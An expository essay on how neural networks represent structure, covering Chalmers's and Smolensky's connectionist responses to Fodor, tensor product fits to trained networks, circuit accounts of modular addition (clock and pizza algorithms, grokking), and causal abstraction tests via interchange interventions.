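Chalmers's encoder took input from three groups of 13 units, compressed it into 13 middle units, and then expanded it into three groups again. When a sentence contained a phrase, the encoder compressed the phrase first and used the result as one of the three inputs. Chalmers argues that if the transformation network had merely memorised its 75 training pairs, it would have done no better than chance on the other 50.

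The test was easier than it sounds because the encoder had already trained on all 250 sentences, including the ones held back from the second network. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up to the experiment, notes that the encoder generalised poorly when it trained on only a sample. It attributes this to the way Chalmers represented the words, rather than to the architecture, and reports 100% generalisation on his original material. Chalmers doesn't offer the network as a model of learning, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive.

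The first set of grids shows how an operation can respect structure without unpacking anything. Reversing the sign of the right-hand column turns the agent vector (1, 1) into the patient vector (1, −1), and the patient vector into the agent vector. Applied to "Ann loves Bill", it gives (1, −1) and (1, 1), which is the code for "Bill loves Ann". It would work for any two names, and at no stage does any unit have to hold a name by itself. (Chalmers's codes were not tensor products, so his network may have done something quite different.)

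So processes can be sensitive to structure even when the constituents are not present in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense. Whether this refutes step 5 of the 1988 argument depends on what "classical" means. If being classical requires concatenation, these networks are not classical. They also don't merely implement a classical program that extracts the names and swaps them, because Fodor and Pylyshyn count the algorithm and the representations as the psychological theory, and both are different here. If functional compositionality is enough, the networks are classical, but a connectionist gives up little by admitting it.

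None of this meets Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a law, because Smolensky chose his fillers, roles and operations by hand, and another engineer could choose different ones.

Neither side persuaded the other. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini used Smolensky's model to argue that connectionists can explain systematic representation without implementing a classical architecture. But *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports finding no major defender of the classical view who had conceded this in print. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) rejected Smolensky's later proposal, in which vectors encode classical trees.

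Martin and Doumas (2019) raise a different objection in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, arguing that a brain could not achieve human compositionality if it bound things together by multiplication. In the example, multiplication leaves Ann ⊗ agent and Bill ⊗ agent with no overlap, since each is zero wherever the other is not, even though both describe an agent. A later layer could still recover the shared role by adding each code's two rows, which gives (1, 1) in both cases. But a system that judged similarity by the overlap of the raw codes would miss it.

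### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Smolensky designed his representations. Networks that learn from examples might arrive at something similar without anyone designing it, and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this by trying to imitate the internal vectors of trained networks. Their imitator, a tensor product encoder, never sees the network's computation. It receives the input as a list of filler–role pairs and produces

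W(filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

where W is a matrix that stretches, rotates and resizes the grid, and b is a fixed vector. The researchers freeze the network and adjust the fillers, roles, W and b until the output is as close as possible to the network's own vector for the same input.

The first experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector of 256 numbers. A second part of each network, the decoder, then writes the sequence out from that vector. Three kinds of recurrent network learned to copy and to reverse sequences of six items drawn from a vocabulary of 20, and each kind reached perfect accuracy on both tasks.

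Zhang and McCoy scored the imitations by R² and substitution accuracy. R² measures how much of the variation in the network's activations the encoder reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It averaged 0.9385 over the six combinations. Substitution accuracy is how often the decoder still writes the right sequence when given the imitation instead of the real vector. It averaged 99.97%, so the variation the encoder missed made almost no difference to the decoder.

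They also used English sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was above 0.90 for embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. For three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), they imitated the vector at the full stop and got an R² above 0.60. They suggest that the language models score lower because they were not trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop. In the worst case, the encoder may still leave close to 40% of the variation unexplained.

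### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy then use the fitted encoders to reconstruct four standard tools of interpretability.

The simplest is the additive analogy. In the sequence networks, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, is close to the vector for 2 5 7. The sequences 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 differ only in the second position, so on the tensor product account, subtracting the vector for 3 1 0 from the vector for 3 5 0 leaves only W((five − one) ⊗ second). Adding this difference to the vector for 2 1 7 replaces the 1 with a 5. Zhang and McCoy computed the difference from the encoder alone, and the analogies it produced were at least as accurate as those made from the networks' own vectors.

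A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the subject of a sentence, off a network's activations. Researchers usually train one from labelled examples. Zhang and McCoy instead build it in three steps. They undo W to recover the grid, multiply the grid by the unbinding vector for "subject", and compare the result with the vector for each word. All three steps are linear, so they can be combined into one matrix, which is the probe. The constructed probes mostly match trained ones, and in the sequence networks both kinds do badly at the same positions.

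Undoing W is the least secure step. For one network, the grid had 4,096 numbers and the network's vector only 256, so the grid could not be recovered exactly from the vector. Zhang and McCoy use a regularised inverse, which damps the directions in which small errors would grow large, and search for the amount of damping that works best. They say they have no principled explanation of why this succeeds. In one trial, the inverse recovered the grid from the encoder's output but not from the network's vector, although the two closely resembled each other.

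The same inverse and unbinding steps also produce a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This autoencoder has one feature for each filler–role pair, such as "actor as subject". It reproduced the activations with an average R² of 0.96, slightly lower than that of autoencoders trained in the usual way.

Activation patching is an intervention, so it gives more direct evidence of whether the structure affects the model's output. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and looks for a change in the output. Zhang and McCoy gave the models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "linguist", and paired them with prompts about an actor. On their account, the two activations should differ by W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject).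 When they used this calculated difference in place of one of the two activations, the effects across layers and positions were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with correlations of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

### Do the fits show shared constituents?

These results show that the contributions of words in their positions add up, but they are weaker evidence that the network uses the same constituent for a word in every position. In one of the sequence experiments, items and positions each had vectors of 64 numbers. There were only 20 items and six positions, so all 120 products can be linearly independent, in which case W can map each one to any vector. The encoder could therefore fit equally well if the network had 120 unrelated codes, such as one for "5 in second place" and another for "5 in third place". Those codes would be a list of atoms, which is what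 Fodor and Pylyshyn accused networks of having.

The four tools would also work on a list of atomic codes, one for each word in each grammatical position. Subtracting "actor as subject" from "linguist as subject" gives a usable difference even if neither code has anything in common with "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy reject atomic codes for natural language because a model would need too many of them. That is plausible for a full vocabulary in every grammatical position, but their own sentences would need only 159 codes (77 subjects, five verbs and 77 objects).

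A better test leaves some combinations out of the data used to fit the encoder. If "scientist" never appears there as a subject, a list of atoms has no code for it in that position. An encoder with shared fillers can combine what it learned about "scientist" as an object with what it learned about other subjects. Zhang and McCoy report that their encoders generalise to held-out pairs in an exploratory experiment, and McCoy and colleagues report the same for cases like "scientist". Such generalisation is evidence of representational systematicity, the reuse of the same constituents across related cases, and supports shared constituents much more directly than a high R² does.

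Additivity is still a substantial finding, since a nonlinear network need not obey it. McCoy and colleagues tested it by fitting tensor products with different sets of roles to networks that reverse lists of letters. Roles that gave each letter's position from both ends reproduced the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten trained copies. Positions counted from the left did poorly, as did a "bag of words", which gives every letter the same role. Roles defined by a letter's neighbours also did worse than the two-ended positions, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 two-ended ones, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the success. The bag of words worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order.

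The two-ended positions also gave good fits across four architectures and three tasks, with ten separately trained networks for each combination. Chalmers thought connectionists still needed an account of development, and this result is relevant to it because training repeatedly produced a similar kind of structure from different random starting points. But all three tasks required the networks to track order, and the training examples were plentiful.

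In all these experiments, the researchers chose the roles by hand. Zhang and McCoy also fixed the length of their sequences and the form of their sentences, so they could assume what the networks had to represent and study only how the networks represented it. They leave more variable structures, such as syntax trees, to later work. A good fit also doesn't show that the network itself uses the chosen roles. For example, two-ended positions include the position counted from the left, so they would also fit a network that used only positions counted from the left.

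A fit also doesn't show how the network produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that any network multiplies fillers by roles. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow.

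## What does a circuit account tell us that the weights do not?

A fitted tensor product describes the layout of a network's vectors but not how the network computes them. For one small transformer, researchers have worked out most of the computation too. The network does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse engineered it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Researchers are still correcting the account, so it is a good case for asking what such an account adds to the weights.

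### Addition as rotation

A clock adds modulo 12: three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock. The network learned to place the numbers 0 to 112 around circles in a similar way. On the circle with frequency k, going from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn. If w is that angle, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Adding b means turning further through the angle wb, and the network finds where this ends up with two identities from school trigonometry:

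cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Every possible answer c then gets a score of cos w(a + b − c). A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always scores highest. The last step needs no further multiplication of inputs, because

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

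and cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers for each answer, which the output weights can hold.

Take 60 + 70 on the circle with k = 14. The number 60 sits at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°, so the first identity gives

(−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

The second gives 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 sits. But 25 sits only about three degrees away from 17 on this circle, and it scores 0.998. One circle would therefore leave the network with almost no margin for error. It uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. With the five weighted equally, which is only roughly true of the real network, the totals are:

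| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **5.00** |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | **−1.97** |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | **1.40** |

The answer 33 does nearly as well as 17 on the first two circles, but its total is only 2.59.

The identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines of a by cosines and sines of b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies its attention to a token by what it copies from that token. Nanda and colleagues found two heads whose attention and copied content both vary at a single frequency, k = 35 for one and k = 52 for the other. The network's other two heads only make the embeddings larger. The products for the remaining three frequencies must therefore come from the MLP. Most of its neurons do behave like such products,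 but the paper does not establish how neurons that only set negative numbers to zero multiply.

### Removing what the account calls irrelevant

The five waves, each with one fitted coefficient, account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This is impressive given that there are 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, but it is still a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured the effects using the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability.

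Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The researchers also identified ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting these raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from a trigonometric formula raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

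The improvements are a slight problem for the account, because if a simplified network does better than the real one, the simplification has removed something that affected the real network's output. The loss was already tiny, around two ten-millionths, so what was removed hardly matters for the answers. But anyone who wanted to explain the network's exact probabilities would have to put it back.

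### Two networks in one, for a while

The network trained on 30% of the pairs and for a long time did well only on those. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and from the outside it looks sudden.

The account let Nanda and colleagues see what happened before the jump. They tracked restricted loss, which is the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, and excluded loss, which is the loss on training pairs with those five removed. During the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was not yet using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose while the restricted loss started to fall. The network was coming to depend on the five frequencies,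 though its accuracy on unseen pairs had barely moved. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only in the last phase, as weight decay, which favours small weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a shift from rote memorisation to principled understanding. Whether or not "understanding" is the right word, someone looking only at behaviour would have placed the change at the wrong point in training.

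*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers trained MLPs on modular addition with so many wrong labels that the networks could not generalise and reached only 0.40% accuracy. The weights nevertheless contained waves with nearly the right relations between them, and idealised networks built from those relations reached 95.8%. An account of these weights is not a summary of what the networks do. To explain well why the networks get almost every answer wrong, it would also have to include the noise that swamps the waves.

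### What is new here, if everything was in the weights?

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explanations answer questions about how an outcome would have differed if something else had been different. A single trace is little help with such questions, but a sceptic who has the weights can compute more traces, and can also change any weight and run the network again. The sceptic can therefore use the weights to answer every such question about the network, one at a time, and more accurately than with the circuit account.

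The weights do not show which questions to ask, since nothing in a list of some 225,000 of them marks "the component with frequency 14" as something to remove. Woodward's approach needs variables to intervene on, and finding them was most of the work in this case. Once researchers have these variables, they can answer whole families of questions without simulation. For example, if a goes up by 5 and b goes down by 5, every circle turns forward and back by the same angle, so the answer stays the same. Someone running the network could confirm this for any number of pairs without learning why it holds.

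The same goes for unseen pairs. There are only 12,769 pairs in all, so one can test every one of them and establish that the network adds correctly. What the test leaves out is why training on less than a third of the pairs was enough. On the circuit account, the cosine peaks at the right answer for every a and b, and whether a pair was in the training set makes no difference. (The network only approximates the cosines. That its errors are too small to change the answer is something the researchers measured rather than derived.)

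Brevity can't be the only advantage of a circuit account, because "it adds modulo 113" is much shorter and predicts every answer. But that description would be equally true of a lookup table with 12,769 entries, and we couldn't tell from it that removing one frequency would do harm while removing another would not. The circuit account leaves out some of the detail in the weights but includes more than the fact that the network adds. It is worth having if the details it keeps make a difference to what we want explained.

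### A square peg and five training runs

Hilary Putnam gave the classic example of this in the 1970s. A board has two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch on each side. A rigid peg with a square end, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, one could deduce this from the positions and forces of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation is that both objects are rigid and that the peg's diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is longer than the round hole is wide.

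The geometric explanation is better partly because it covers more cases. A steel peg and a wooden peg are made of different particles but fail to fit for the same reason. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where different lower-level arrangements have the same higher-level property. The particle explanation also doesn't separate relevant details from irrelevant ones, so it includes the grain of the wood alongside the length of the diagonal.

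Nanda and colleagues had a case like the steel peg, because they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. One copy learned the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another learned 40, 44 and 53, and the other two learned four frequencies each. The numbers in the five networks' traces for 60 + 70 would have little in common, but all five networks turn around circles and add up cosines. In each new copy, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing all the other frequencies improved performance. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the original result for 113 numbers and examined how far this similarity between networks extends to other tasks.

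Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, later objected that we don't have to share Putnam's preference. The geometrical explanation unifies more cases, and the particle explanation explains one of them in more depth, so which is better depends on what we want. This seems right, and it applies to networks. Someone debugging one copy needs to know that it uses frequency 14, but someone asking why transformers of this kind generalise would do better with an account that doesn't specify the frequencies.

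Abstraction can also go too far, because there is always a more abstract description that covers more cases. "It adds" describes every network that gets addition problems right. The peg example works because the geometric description still includes what stops the peg from passing through the hole.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that two networks can give the same answers but have different circuit accounts, so a circuit account does not follow from behaviour. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to be the same for every input. Both reached perfect accuracy.

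"The Clock and the Pizza" calls the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the "clock" and describes a second one, the "pizza". In the pizza, attention is fixed, so a head can't multiply one input by another, but it can add them. Adding the points for a and b gives their midpoint, up to a factor of two. On a clock face, the pairs 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and both have their midpoint on the line from the centre to 3. The pair 8 + 10 makes 18, which is also 6 o'clock, and its midpoint is on the opposite side, towards 9. All three midpoints are therefore on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint, which is why the algorithm is named after a pizza.

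The midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, or its opposite. The network has to double it, and this is where it gets by without multiplying. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Two neurons that set negative numbers to zero can produce an absolute value, much as the toy network with two hidden units produced the distance between two numbers. The score for answer c comes out at about

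|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first measures how far the midpoint is from the centre, and it is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although 12 + 6 makes 6 and 1 + 7 makes 8. A pizza network needs several circles so that numbers opposite each other on one circle aren't opposite on another.

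The two formulas predict different behavior, and Zhong and colleagues tested those predictions. After they cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the network with ordinary attention got 100%.

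These two networks give the same answers but different scores, so an observer could tell them apart by their confidence without looking inside them. But the observer would have to know to plot confidence against a − b, and the reason for doing that came from a hypothesis about their internal workings.

Neither the clock nor the pizza account applied to most of the training runs. In one set of experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and around 10% of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for later work. So even for modular addition, the two accounts covered only the networks that people knew how to interpret.

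### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

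59 and 113 are prime, so the exact theorem does not help. The researchers argue that the networks use approximate versions of those sets instead. For a given frequency, a neuron is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers close together on that circle. At k = 14, for example, 17 and 25 are neighbours modulo 113. Another frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the number that is in the active groups for every frequency.

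This abstraction omits a good deal, including whether the network multiplies or takes midpoints. It is still more informative than "it adds", because it has consequences that could have been false. For example, it implies that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clocks, pizzas and MLPs, except for one-layer MLPs that receive each number as a separate input unit, which use every frequency. They also trained networks modulo 66, which does have factors, and these networks favoured the frequencies that match the exact sets.

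In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that there are two circuits to unify. Several of them also worked on the earlier paper, and the two positions are not entirely consistent. They downloaded the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons, grouping the neurons by frequency. If the clock account were right, these inputs should trace the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Activity in the clock network was also strongest where a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur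 naturally in practice".

If so, the clock account of that network was wrong about an intermediate step, rather than too detailed. The measured differences between the networks' output scores remain, so their computations must differ somewhere, and "the same algorithm" here means the same up to a point in the computation. The ablation results on the original network also stand, because they concerned what the neurons send to the output, while the new finding casts doubt on what the neurons were thought to receive. The finding does bear on the question Nanda and colleagues left open, since neurons that receive midpoints can use absolute values to get the effect of multiplying.

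The claim that a circuit account is more than a summary of behaviour loses its neatest example but comes out somewhat stronger. All these networks had perfect accuracy, so testing them on more sums could not have settled whose account of them was right. Researchers settled part of the dispute by looking at activations. A circuit account can therefore be wrong even if it fits every answer the network gives, so it is not just a summary of those answers.

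*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds detail that both earlier accounts lacked, for a two-layer network without attention. Each neuron carries a wave of one frequency and gives a noisy, biased signal. Each frequency has many neurons whose waves start at evenly spread points, so their errors cancel, as errors do in a vote among many independent voters. The paper also explains how a neuron gets its frequency. Its random starting weights contain all the frequencies, and the one that starts largest and best aligned grows fastest and crowds out the rest.

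*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the start. Waves can solve the task, but that doesn't explain why training on sums should produce them. Chalmers had earlier found the same gap in connectionist accounts of systematicity.

### Sameness without a name for the algorithm

Disputes like this one arise because people have to propose an algorithm before they can ask whether two networks share it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to answer that question without first proposing an algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

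To apply it to networks 1 and 2, they make variants of network 1 by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. A variant should still run whatever algorithm network 1 runs. They then measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's internal representations into another's. If the variants are reliably closer to network 1 than to network 2, the two networks differ in more than irrelevant detail. If the variants are closer to network 2 as often as to network 1, the two networks count as equivalent, and a score called congruity approaches 1.

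The researchers calibrated the score on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built a hundred networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks. The score therefore reflected whether two networks' algorithms belonged to the same family, as well as whether they were the same algorithm.

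The more interesting test used language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small Pythia model shares its algorithm with one many times its size, researchers could learn about both by studying the small one. The paper can't fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between the smallest Pythia model and the medium GPT-2.

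The method still requires some knowledge of the circuit, because someone has to know which parts are irrelevant before altering them. Its reliance on linear transformations also affects which networks it counts as the same. Suppose one modular addition network uses the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another uses 40, 44 and 53. No linear transformation turns the first network's waves into the second's across all inputs. The method would probably classify these networks as different, while Nanda and colleagues consider them two cases of one algorithm. Both answers are defensible, and which is right depends on whether the frequencies are part of what we want to explain.

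### Mechanisms and virtues

Two philosophical approaches offer more general standards for accounts like these. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from the life sciences, where explaining something often means identifying the parts responsible and working out what each does and how they work together. They criticise much research on explainable AI for studying a system through separate questions and never showing how it works as a whole. They want explanations to show the system's functional organisation, which requires coordinating several methods of discovery. The work on modular addition fits this description well. The periodic embeddings suggested what the neurons might be doing, and researchers then used interventions to check whether they did it.

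Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask how to choose between existing explanations. They cite a case in which two teams studied the same network, trained on a related mathematical task, and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They require an explanation to be causal, mechanistic and falsifiable. They also list virtues that they take to be signs that an explanation is true, and give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

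Some of these have formulas. The accuracy of an explanation E is the probability it gives to the data already in hand, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data nobody had when E was devised. E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Ptolemy's epicycles fail this test because one can always add another to fit a new observation. The account of the first modular addition network does well, because changing frequency 14 to 15 would make it no longer fit the network, and deleting frequency 14 would make it a little simpler but much less accurate.

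The formula's result depends heavily on what counts as data. If the data are only the network's answers, "it adds modulo 113" is the better explanation, because it is accurate and far simpler than anything about circles. If the data include activations and the results of ablations, it leaves most of them unexplained. By the mechanists' standard, those data should be included because the aim was to find out how the network works, not just what it computes. But that standard alone doesn't favour the pizza over the clock, since both describe organised parts and what they do. The virtues help to choose between them, because the pizza formula fitted the fixed-attention network's scores much better than the clock formula and was hardly more complicated. The two approaches answer different questions, and neither is a complete account of what makes a circuit explanation good.

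### It is only a toy

All the detailed work above concerns networks that do one piece of arithmetic. Researchers could test every input, and they could recognise the relevant mathematics because it had been known for centuries. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took much manual effort, that their training measures apply only to small networks on this task, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

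This objection does little to weaken the claim that a circuit account *can* explain something the weights leave obscure. One worked case is enough to establish that, and a small one is best because every step can be checked. But it is a serious objection to applying the conclusion to language models. Nobody has a formula for what a language model should do with an arbitrary sentence, so no one can recognise the algorithm in advance or prove that it gives the right result. The comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia is evidence from real language models, but it shows at most that some share an algorithm for one narrow kind of sentence, and its account of that algorithm is less complete than the one for addition.

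The history of the toy case should also make people cautious. The 2023 network had a single layer, and its discoverers described it as fully reverse engineered. Within a few months researchers had found a rival algorithm, and by the end of 2025 there was evidence that the original one might not occur in the networks that seemed to use it. The periodic structure and the ablation results held up, but the explanation of how the parts produced them changed. McCracken and colleagues still don't know why adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own embeddings, makes it use so few frequencies. Since explaining a one-layer network that adds has kept researchers busy for three years, a plausible explanation of a large model that has passed only one or two interventions probably has some wrong steps.

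## How can we test the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm?

Removing one frequency from a modular addition network shows that the network needs it, but not whether the network runs the clock or the pizza algorithm. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. The size of the effect can also mislead. When researchers disable an attention head, for example, later components can partly compensate, more on some inputs than on others. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, and then predict what else should change under an intervention and what should stay the same.

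Causal abstraction uses a whole algorithm to predict what happens when we change a network's internal states. It treats the algorithm as a small machine whose internal states we can also change. The network runs the algorithm if matching changes to the two always have matching effects.

### Same and different

The standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983. A participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. Two diamonds next to two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a diamond and a square next to a smile and a frown. Two diamonds next to a smile and a frown get a "no". The task gets its name from asking whether two relations are equal. Adult humans and chimpanzees can do it, and so can two-year-olds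 with some help from explicit symbols, but pigeons have not managed it. Some researchers argued that it requires a symbolic architecture.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the obvious algorithm as a small circuit. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1, and three steps:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
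C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

They also built a network by hand to run this algorithm. Its first hidden layer has four units, and ReLU means replacing a negative number with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the distance between the first two inputs, and h₃ + h₄ is the distance between the other two. Call these distances p and q. A second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output unit combines them:

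y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

The last two output weights have to be −0.99. Some copies of the paper have 0.99, but then y would be 1.98 whenever both pairs were mismatched, and the network would wrongly output "no". The example simplifies one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer treatment of the theory, where the formula subtracts both terms. With inputs of 0 and 1, |p − q| would be enough by itself. The subtracted terms matter in the longer version, where each object is a pair of arbitrary numbers and the objects in one mismatched pair can differ by more than those in another.

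To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment map. Here x₁ to x₄ correspond to A₁ to A₄. The units h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The units h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way, and C is 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so we leave it out of the map.

### Swapping in a hidden state

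Suppose we run the network on (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer should be "no". To perform an interchange intervention, we then run the network on some input that begins (1, 0), note the values of h₁ and h₂, and copy them into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1).

| | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
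| After the swap | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, the same input gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. The matching intervention sets B₁ to 0, the value it has for inputs that begin (1, 0). B₁ and B₂ are then equal, so C becomes 1, and the output flips in both the algorithm and the network.

The network's input was still (1, 1, 0, 1), for which "yes" is the wrong answer. The network passes the test if it makes the same mistake that the algorithm would make after the same change to its internal state. A network could get every answer right and still fail this test.

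Geiger, Harding and Icard state the general requirement as an equation. Let L be the network (the low-level system) and H the algorithm (the high-level one). Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the function that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Then

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

must hold for every intervention in the set under consideration. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same thing as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

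The hand-built network has only sixteen possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose one input to run and one to copy from. The network gives the algorithm's output after every swap, for both B₁ and B₂. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output.

A graded score is useful because, as Sun and Toneva point out, the exact relation either holds or doesn't, which makes it hard to assess an explanation that is partly right. But it isn't clear what to conclude from a score just below 100%. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the algorithm except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state it normally has for matching pairs. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler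 algorithm may still be the better explanation. With it, we can say that the network gets the answer wrong because it misrepresents this pair as matching.

### Looking in the right coordinates

Networks that learn from examples rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can spoil the test. The network has two inputs, a and b, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units compute

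h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b
h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the other inputs, so the network is always right.

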